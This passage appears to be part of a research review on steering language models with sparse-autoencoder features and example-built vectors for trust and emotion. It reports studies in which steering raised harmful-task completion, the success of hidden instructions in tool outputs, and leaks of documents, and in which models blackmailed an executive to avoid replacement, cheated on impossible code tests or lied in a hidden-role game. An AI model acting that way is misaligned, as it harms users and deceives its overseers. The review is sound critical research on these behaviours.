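Steering a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave more coherent text, with vocabulary almost as varied as normal. Lowering the feature reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider this their cleanest case of a label that describes only part of what a feature does. But only the "we" voice is unexpected, because the label already implies a fall in disclaimers, and most answers still contained one. They also screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen for a second coherent voice and found no further cases, so it is unclear how common the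 problem is.

### Removing features together, and random directions

The second row of the grid tests whether some features can compensate for the loss of others. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the disclaimer feature, a philosophy of mind feature or a wonder feature on its own at a strength of 500, the model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three, the model sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe, titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with meaningless codes in place of the content.

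Subtracting three directions at a strength of 500 each is a bigger push than subtracting one at 500. Three unit vectors at right angles have a sum of length √3 (about 1.73). These three overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91. The combined push is 500 × 1.91 = 955, so a fair comparison uses a single direction at a strength of about 1,000.

| What was subtracted | Size of push | Outputs with meaningless codes |
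|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 955 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy-of-mind feature alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| One of 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| One of five other sets of three features | About 955 | 0 of 360 |

The random directions serve as controls because a large push in any direction disturbs a model, as in Luikham's study of deception. Here they reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third but rarely produced the codes. The other sets of three features often damaged the text in different ways, with 8 to 54 percent of outputs looping or breaking down. So the codes are specific to these features. The evidence that all three are needed is weaker, because the uncertainty ranges for 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 overlap slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting a single feature at matched size did about as much damage as subtracting three.

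Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least some of these features to fill a text with sensible content. Their method doesn't quite test that, because it subtracts a fixed amount whether or not a feature is active. Features for philosophy and wonder are probably close to zero in a soup recipe, so subtracting 500 removes almost nothing and pushes the stream to values it doesn't normally take. Setting the features to zero would be a better test of whether the model needs them.

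If lowering a trust feature has no effect on the model's behaviour, related features may be compensating for it. If raising it changes the behaviour, a random change of the same size to the model's activations might have done so too. Chojnacki's steering experiment in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not control for either possibility.

### Reading a concept and writing it

A feature can detect a concept well and still be useless for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. They start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these 20:

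S_in = (top-activating tokens among the 20) / (all top-activating tokens)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature strongly. They find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest as the next word and compute

P = (1 − r / V) × p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Because V is in the hundreds of thousands, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is roughly the probability that steering adds.

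A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Raising this feature a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Raising that feature makes the model write fluent sentences that mention hair.

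In random samples of features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features with high input scores were typically in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores in the last third. This is a problem for Freiesleben's criterion, under which a part of a model must both respond to a concept and change that concept's role in the output. The feature that best detects trust may be in a different layer from the one that best produces it.

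However, both scores depend on tokens, as output-based labels do, so they are less suited to abstract concepts. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, yet Ronge and colleagues had the most success with steering in those layers.

The few features with two high scores have a different drawback. One fires on "contact" and also promotes it, but steering with it makes the model write "lenses", because that word often follows "contact". A feature for the word "trust" could similarly produce "fund" or "worthy".

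Good detection doesn't guarantee useful steering in larger models either. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a feature in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 that distinguishes things the model knows about from things it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.81. Steering with several features induced hallucinations instead of improving calibration. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks, picking the features with the highest statistical scores, such as contrast scores, does not give the best steering.

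### Effects that change with the context

Even a feature with a strong effect may not have the same effect in every prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) set one feature to zero in many prompts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Setting a feature to zero always changes the residual stream along the same direction, but later layers process that change together with the rest of the prompt.

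One study compared two kinds of feature in Gemma 2 2B: those tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and those that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever the word is. Only 25 of 10,632 information features and 3 of 239 operation features changed the scores in one consistent direction. About 19 percent of information features and about 1 percent of operation features had effects that varied within a few dimensions or showed a similar partial pattern.

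The model still depended on the operation features. In one task, the prompt paired trigger words with labels, and the model had to give the right label for a new list of words. Removing nine operation features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 94 percent on average.

A feature for the model's reliance on its user would probably belong to the second kind. Relying on a user's claim to be a nurse might mean stating a dose, while relying on a claim to have a backup might mean giving a command to wipe a disk. The tokens have nothing in common, so Hoang and colleagues' method would classify the effect as inconsistent even if the feature made the model more trusting every time. Researchers would have to judge the model's behaviour to detect that effect.

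### The AxBench dispute

Some researchers doubt that steering with SAE features works well enough to be worth using. The main evidence is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. It steers a model towards a concept while the model follows an unrelated instruction. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

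score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A response that just repeats "hair" therefore scores zero, no matter how clearly it includes the concept.

SAE features did badly on AxBench. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, also did much better than SAE features. Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had used the wrong features, and repeated the test after discarding features with low output scores. The table gives results for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

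| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| SAE features, AxBench's result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, repeated without a filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared before they filtered anything, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the rating model was inconsistent. The filter also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, while the other methods' scores include every concept. The results show that some SAE features steer well and that the output score helps find them, but not that SAEs would match LoRA on a concept chosen in advance, such as trust.

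Jørgensen and Hansen also blamed the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, removed those with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. When they used the tags as labels and a separate steering strength for each feature, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result on several forums, but it remained worse than prompting.

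Part of this gain may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. But on the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed, which suggests that the tags were also better labels. The selected features also steered better under their old labels, and removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. So a feature that reliably detects a popular topic often produces it too, even though Arad's random samples showed a division between detecting a concept and producing it.

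Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it more useful for checking labels than for products. That seems right for topics such as baseball, but for trust, AxBench's concept rating would reward talk about trust rather than trusting behavior. An assistant could get full marks for working a remark about trust into every answer, and zero for acting on a user's unverifiable claim without mentioning trust.

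### When a conclusion depends on the labels

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used features to investigate whether a model's statements about itself are sincere. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and requested an honest answer.

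They steered the model with features whose labels concern deception or role-play, such as "acts of deception and dishonesty". In each trial they picked two to four of these at random and either lowered or raised them all. The model claimed to be conscious in 96 percent of the 50 trials with the features lowered and 16 percent of the 50 with them raised.

Berg and colleagues reason that if the model's claims to be conscious were role-play, raising features for role-play should produce more of them. Raising those features produced fewer, so the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious. They do not claim that the model is conscious, but their argument holds only if the features control deception and role-play as the labels suggest.

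The first of three checks either replaced the instruction to focus on focusing with a request to write about Roman history or a request for ideas about consciousness, or removed it. The model then never reported experience, whether the features were turned up or down, so turning them down probably doesn't just make the model say yes to everything.

The second check used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 44 percent truthfully with the features lowered and 20 percent with them raised. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features affect honesty in general. But they compare the two steered conditions only with each other, so the gap could be because raising the features damages the model's answers. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may also be a mistake rather than a lie.

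The third check tested whether lowering the features undoes safety training, which teaches many models to deny being conscious. If it does, the model might also produce violent or toxic text. Ratings for such text stayed at or near the minimum with the features lowered, which counts against a general loss of safety training. The model could still have learned to deny consciousness separately from learning to refuse harmful requests. Raising the features increased the average toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale. Berg and colleagues treat this as no systematic change, but it is not obvious why a feature that controlled only honesty would make text more toxic.

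The most serious objection comes from another experiment on the same model. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a feature with the same label as one of Berg's, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and failed to stop the model from lying in their hidden-role game. It would be odd for a feature to control whether the model is honest about consciousness but not whether it lies about its team.

The steered answers suggest a simpler explanation, that the features make deception a more likely topic. With the features raised, one answer was "I am a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another described the model's words as "a fabrication". A feature that makes text about illusions and fabrication more likely would lead the model to deny being conscious when asked, whatever the model represents about itself. One of the six features that Berg and colleagues show is about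 concealing an artificial nature, so raising it could also make the model mention being a machine. With the features lowered, the model gave short answers such as "Yes. I am here. Now.", which continue the meditative style of the prompt.

Berg and colleagues report no comparison with random features or directions, so it is also unclear how much of the change depends on these particular features. Researchers could test honesty more directly by giving the model the same instruction to focus on focusing, then asking questions with known answers, such as whether it has a body or can remember yesterday's conversations. If lowering the features also led the model to make false claims about these, it would be hard to argue that lowering them makes it more honest.

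Even if the features are labeled accurately, steering them would not settle whether the model's claims about experience are true. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could describe experiences by imitating human writing without representing this as role-play. Features for deception and role-play would then have nothing to detect, and lowering their activation would not make the model's claims more reliable.

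## Directions for trust and emotion built from examples

Researchers can compute a direction for trust without an SAE. They decide what they mean by trust, collect texts that do and don't show it, and compute the direction from the model's activations on those texts. They know from the start what the direction is meant to represent, whereas a feature found in an SAE's dictionary has to be interpreted afterwards. But if the two sets of texts differ in more than trust, the direction will include those differences too.

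### Three ways to compute a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. Researchers average the activations over the texts that show trust, do the same for the texts that don't, and subtract:

v = mean(x | trust) − mean(x | no trust)

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, one for reliance on another person and one for warmth. Two stories about trust give the activations (2, 1) and (2, 5), with a mean of (2, 3). Two stories about distrust give (0, −1) and (0, 3), with a mean of (0, 1). Subtracting the distrust mean from the trust mean gives a "trust" direction of (2, 2), which weights warmth and reliance equally because the trust stories happened to be warmer.

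A story's score is the dot product of its activations with this direction. The cooler trust story scores 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 6, and the warmer distrust story also scores 6, so the score doesn't separate them. Pairing each trust story with an equally warm distrust story would make the difference (2, 0). Every trust story would then score 4 and every distrust story 0.

A trained probe would do better on the unmatched stories. Training finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and here it would put all the weight on reliance, which is 2 in every trust story and 0 in every distrust story. But a real model has thousands of dimensions, so a probe can often separate its training texts using quirks that don't appear in other texts.

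The third method optimises a vector for its effect on the output. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) uses pairs of replies to the same message, one trusting (r_T) and one distrusting (r_D). It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the steering vector to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(dβ [log(π_d(r_T) / π_0(r_T)) − log(π_d(r_D) / π_0(r_D))])

Here π_0 is the probability of a reply without steering, and π_d is its probability with d times the vector added to the model's activations, where d is randomly set to +1 or −1. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. With d = +1 and β = 0.5, a vector that has no effect gives a loss of 0.69. A vector that triples the probability of the trusting reply and halves that of the distrusting one gives a loss of 0.34. With d = −1, the goal reverses, so subtracting the vector should make replies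 less trusting.

A difference of means summarises how activations differ between existing texts. An optimised vector is chosen only for its effect on the output, so it could push the activations to values they never normally take. It is therefore good for controlling the model but weaker evidence about what the model represents.

### Steering an assistant's trust in its user

Lasnier and colleagues used BiPO to control whether an assistant acts on a user's unverifiable claims. They had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 conversations, each ending with a user's message and two possible replies. Both replies help the user, but the assistant relies on the user's word in only one.

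In one conversation, a volunteer wants to overwrite a shared code repository and says the other volunteers have already deleted their copies. The trusting reply gives the plain command, and the distrusting one gives a version that stops if someone else has added work. In another, the user rejects the assistant's torque figure for a bolt and cites an email from the manufacturer. The trusting reply accepts the new figure, while the distrusting one accepts it only if the updated sheet confirms it.

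The conversations cover Mayer's three components of trustworthiness. For ability, users claim credentials or report finished steps. For benevolence, they make requests that could hurt themselves or others. For integrity, they change their story or ask for trust after a mistake. The researchers read 60 examples and found both replies helpful in all of them. They agreed with the intended label for the trusting reply 88 percent of the time. Trusting replies averaged 165 words and distrusting ones 174, so length is probably not an important confound.

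The training set had 1,800 conversations, and the test set had 200. The six models come from the Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 families and have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model got two sets of vectors, each with one vector per layer. The first set steers the user's last message, and the second steers the assistant's reply as the model writes it. On the test conversations, another language model compared steered replies with unsteered ones and picked the more trusting. Raising the steering strength from −2 to +2 made replies more trusting in all six models, with either set. The judging model agreed with people on 78 percent of a sample of 60 comparisons.

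The researchers then ran three safety tests with the user-message vectors added to every user message and every tool output, such as a web page or a list of bank transactions. In AgentHarm, an agent gets requests to carry out harmful tasks. In AgentDojo, its tasks are ordinary, but the tool outputs contain hidden malicious instructions. In Agentic Misalignment, the model reads emails saying it will soon be replaced or restricted, and gets a chance to blackmail an executive, leak documents or cancel an emergency alert. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

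| Measure | Model | Strength −2 | 0 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on harmful tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | 11.2 | 25.5 | 42.5 |
| Score on matching harmless tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | 35.0 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Score on harmful tasks | Olmo 3 7B | 1.7 | 8.4 | 21.0 |
| Score on matching harmless tasks | Olmo 3 7B | 7.2 | 30.3 | 37.9 |
| Success of hidden instructions | Qwen3.5 27B | 7.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| Harmful actions after reading the emails | Qwen3.5 9B | 1.7 | 21.0 | 33.7 |

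Subtracting the vectors raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 70B refused from 45 to 70 percent, and its score fell much less on harmless tasks than on harmful ones. Olmo 3 7B's scores on both kinds of task fell by more than three quarters, and it refused slightly fewer harmful requests than before, so it mostly became worse at its tasks.

Milder steering did less damage. At strengths of −1 and +1, the models' average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and tool use stayed within 2.7 points of their accuracy without steering. Qwen3.5 9B's score on a difficult reasoning test fell from 22.6 percent to 13.3 percent at −2 and 15.1 percent at +2.

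The vectors seem to change how much the model relies on whichever text they steer, which is much closer to trust than to general caution. The distrusting replies are also more cautious, but if the vectors controlled caution in general, steering only the user messages in AgentDojo should have made the model better at resisting the hidden instructions. With this steering, the instructions' success rate no longer fell, and for Qwen3.5 9B it rose from 14 to 21 percent at a strength of −2.

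The blackmail results are harder to explain, because nobody in that scenario asks the model to do anything harmful. Yet in one version, subtracting the vectors cut Qwen3.5 27B's blackmail rate from 76 to 8 percent. The model may have stopped believing the emails, which would still be a kind of distrust, or it may have become less likely to take any bold action. Adding the vectors did not consistently increase blackmail, but it did increase leaks in most models when an outsider asked for confidential documents. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B leaked them in all 25 runs, up from none.

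### Two nearly unrelated trust directions

The user-message and reply vectors come from the same conversations and have similar effects on the replies, but they point in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.06 and +0.17 in the six models. User-message vectors that Lasnier and colleagues trained on English, Chinese, Spanish and French versions of the conversations were more alike, with similarities of 0.56 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5 9B. A vector's direction therefore depended much more on whether it acts on the user message or the reply than on the language. But the translations tell the same stories, so any confounds in the English conversations would also make the vectors for different languages similar.

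The two sets may have different effects. Steering the user's message could make the model represent the user as more reliable, while steering the reply could just make the model write as a trusting assistant would, with fewer phrases such as "please double-check". Only the first effect would be evidence about how the model represents its user. Someone looking for a trust feature in an SAE might likewise find different features on user messages and on replies, rather than a single trust feature.

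Lasnier and colleagues caution that a steering effect does not show that trust has a unique direction, or one separate from those of related concepts. They compared their vectors with directions for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found average similarities below 0.02. Low similarity by itself is weak evidence that the concepts are separate, because the two sets of trust vectors are also nearly unrelated to each other and still have similar effects.

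They therefore steered with the other directions too. Refusal steering badly damaged performance on harmless tasks, and sycophancy steering changed most scores by less than 5 points. But they applied the sycophancy direction at one layer and the trust vectors at every layer. A trust vector for a single layer, at a strength of −2, lowered Qwen3.5 9B's rate of harmful actions from 21.0 to only 14.7 percent, while the full set lowered it to 1.7 percent. Much of the apparent difference between trust and sycophancy could come from the number of layers steered.

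### Comparing a trust vector with theories of trust

Debnath and colleagues used the difference of means to test which theory of human trust best matches how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, represents trust. GPT-4o wrote 100 one-sentence stories in which an engineer called Katherine trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 showing the opposite. For each set, the researchers averaged GPT-J's activations over all tokens and layers, then subtracted one average from the other to get a trust vector. They built vectors for the concepts in five theories in the same way and measured how similar each was to the trust vector.

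The theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone had the highest average similarity, at 0.73. It treats trust as a mental state based on beliefs about the other party's competence, willingness and predictability. The theories of Marsh, McAllister and McKnight scored between 0.66 and 0.70, and Mayer's had the lowest score, at 0.45.

Mayer's theory scored low because of two of its nine concepts. Risk had a similarity of −0.85 to trust, and benevolence −0.14, although the theory links both positively to trust. Without them, its average would be 0.72, almost the same as the highest score.

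The stories about risk don't fit Mayer's theory well. They show Katherine being willing or unwilling to take a risk to help Alice, which is closer to sacrifice. In Mayer's theory, the risk comes from depending on what Alice might do. Two of the other concepts, confidence and cooperation, scored about 0.9, but Mayer distinguishes both from trust. The ranking is therefore a poor test of how well his theory fits the model.

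Benevolence is more puzzling, because its stories show Alice either kindly helping Katherine or deliberately harming her. The cooperation stories also concern Alice helping Katherine, and their vector had a similarity of 0.90 to trust. Such a large gap between similar concepts suggests that something other than meaning affects the vectors. One possible cause is the length of the stories. In many language models the first token has far larger activations than the rest, so it affects the average more when the text is short. If the positive stories were longer than the negative ones for some concepts and shorter for others, this alone could produce strong positive and negative similarities. Using stories of equal length, or leaving out the first token, would test this explanation.

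### Readers' ratings as labels

Labels can also come from people's judgments of real texts. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, used readers' trustworthiness ratings of 1,400 first-person accounts of purchases. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best probes distinguished high from low ratings with 62 to 67 percent accuracy.

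This is weaker than it sounds, because each model has roughly 800 to 1,000 heads and the test set had only 280 accounts. Even if no head carried information about the ratings, and the two ratings were equally common, the best head would reach about 60 percent by chance. But models fine-tuned on the ratings reached only 63 to 67 percent, so the ratings may be hard to predict from the text by any method.

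Yeo and colleagues conclude that the models learned about trustworthiness in their original training. But they prompted the model to rate each account's trustworthiness as "high" or "low" and recorded the activations just before it answered, so the probes may have picked up a judgment that the model made only because it was asked.

They also report strong probe results for fairness, certainty and the author's own responsibility for events, and link these to how people form trust. As with other probes, these results don't show that the models use the information. They measured performance with F1, which can be high just because a label is common. If 80 percent of accounts had a label, a probe that always predicted it would score 0.89. The ratings measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust.

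### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has applied the difference of means on a much larger scale. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list doesn't include trust, but it includes related words such as "suspicious", "vulnerable" and "dependent".

1. Claude wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a student losing a scholarship. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms.
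2. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion, they took the average over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral texts, found the main directions in which its activations varied there, and removed these from every emotion vector.

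Using the same topics for every emotion reduces topic confounds, and the last step removes some of the remaining ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, that step would remove warmth from the trust direction if neutral texts varied mainly in warmth.

To validate the vectors, the researchers searched a large collection of other texts for the passages that activated them most, and these passages illustrated the right emotions. The vectors also promoted suitable tokens, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate". They also activated on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, including one from a user who had just received an eviction notice.

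In the most informative test, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Only the dose varied. When it rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy, so the model must have combined the dose with the rest of the message.

Steering with the vectors changed several kinds of behaviour:

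- **Preferences.** The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303.
- **Blackmail.** An earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22 percent of runs of one scenario. Adding "desperate" at 5 percent of the residual stream's average length raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero.
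- **Cheating on code tests.** In seven programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, moving "desperate" from −10 to +10 percent raised the rate of cheating from about 5 to 70 percent.
- **Sycophancy.** Adding "loving" made Claude encourage a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. Subtracting it made the reply blunter.

Comparing emotions partly controls for the effect of disturbing the model. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so disturbing the model by a given amount doesn't simply make it behave worse. Anger increased blackmail at low strength but reduced it at high strength, where the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

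In one programming task, adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat every time, though the example transcript shows no clear sign of desperation. If the vector controlled only the topic, the model would have written about despair. The vector was built from depictions of desperate characters, but it changed the model's behavior, which the labelled deception features did not do in the hidden-role game.

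The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, rather than one character's mood throughout a conversation. In dialogues, the researchers found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the emotion of the other speaker. It made no difference whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. Trust could be divided the same way, with one direction for a speaker who trusts and another for a listener who does.

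Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state, even when the character hides it or has no reason to express it. On held-out dialogues, the probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But it activated only weakly on ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, and testing it on similar dialogues could not reveal this.

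### What vocabulary can explain

A story written without emotion words can still contain other words associated with an emotion, as in Keeman's scenes. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much those other words reveal about the emotion. He used static word vectors, which represent each word by one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Averaging these vectors over a story ignores word order and context.

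Anthropic had not released its stories, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. He built the emotion directions with Anthropic's method. On new topics, they identified the right emotion 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent by guessing, and had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Directions made only from the word vectors of the emotion names had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

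Identifying emotions in such stories is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than word associations. Barenholtz points out that his method can't test the steering results or the scenarios where only a number changes. Both are better evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. For trust, a similar test could change only one detail in a user's message to make the claim implausible, such as whether a nurse reports 3 or 300 patients on the night shift.

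### Choosing between examples and features

Examples make the intended meaning explicit, so anyone who reads the risk stories for GPT-J can object that they are about sacrifice. Examples can also target behavior directly, as in TrustMI. By contrast, the trust feature in the Prisoner's Dilemma study hardly affected the game.

A direction built from examples of a concept also depends on which examples the researchers subtract. Barenholtz discusses a study of pain in 25 open models, where the pain direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the fear direction. The researchers had subtracted control sentences that included frightening ones, which removed part of what pain and fear share. When they used neutral sentences as the baseline for both directions, the similarity rose to 0.58. A trust vector might likewise look distinct from liking or confidence only because of its negative examples.

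Researchers also can't use examples to find a concept they didn't think to look for. Wang and colleagues found several features for sarcasm and satire in misaligned models, and few people would have collected examples of sarcasm to explain why a model gives harmful advice. SAEs are better suited to finding such unexpected concepts. For a concept that researchers can define and test, such as an assistant's reliance on its user, examples have so far given more convincing results.

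### Cleaning a concept vector with SAE features

The two approaches can also work together. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start with labelled examples and use an SAE to remove what they consider noise. They run both groups of texts through the SAE and keep the k features whose average activations differ most between the groups. They set the other features to zero, rebuild the activations and compute the concept vector from these. With the difference of means, the result is

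v_clean = Σ (mean f_i with concept − mean f_i without) d_i + (mean error with concept − mean error without)

The sum covers only the k features that the method keeps. The method also adds back the error, which is the part of the activations that the SAE can't reconstruct. It therefore removes only features that differ little between the groups. If the trust examples are much warmer than the others, the method will keep a warmth feature. It can reduce random noise from a small or varied set of examples, but not a consistent confound.

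They tested the method on six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, using 50 prompts per concept. They measured success as the increase in the percentage of answers that show the intended behaviour. The table gives the average over the six concepts, calculated from their results.

| Method | No cleaning | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
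|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Trained probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Zhao and colleagues report that cleaning generally helps both methods, but they compare the original vector with the best of the four cleaned versions for each concept. For any fixed k, cleaning made the trained probe worse on average, and it improved the difference of means by at most 4 points. With 50 prompts per concept, differences this small could easily be chance. In a separate experiment, amplifying the discarded features generally made steering less successful. This fits the idea that those features are noise, but they may do harm only when amplified.

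The formula also suggests using SAEs to inspect a concept vector instead of cleaning it automatically. Researchers could list the features that contribute most to a trust vector and read the passages where each one fires. If some respond to friendship, politeness or office life, the examples probably contain a confound. Researchers could then write better-matched pairs, or remove those features and check whether the vector still changes how much the model relies on its user.
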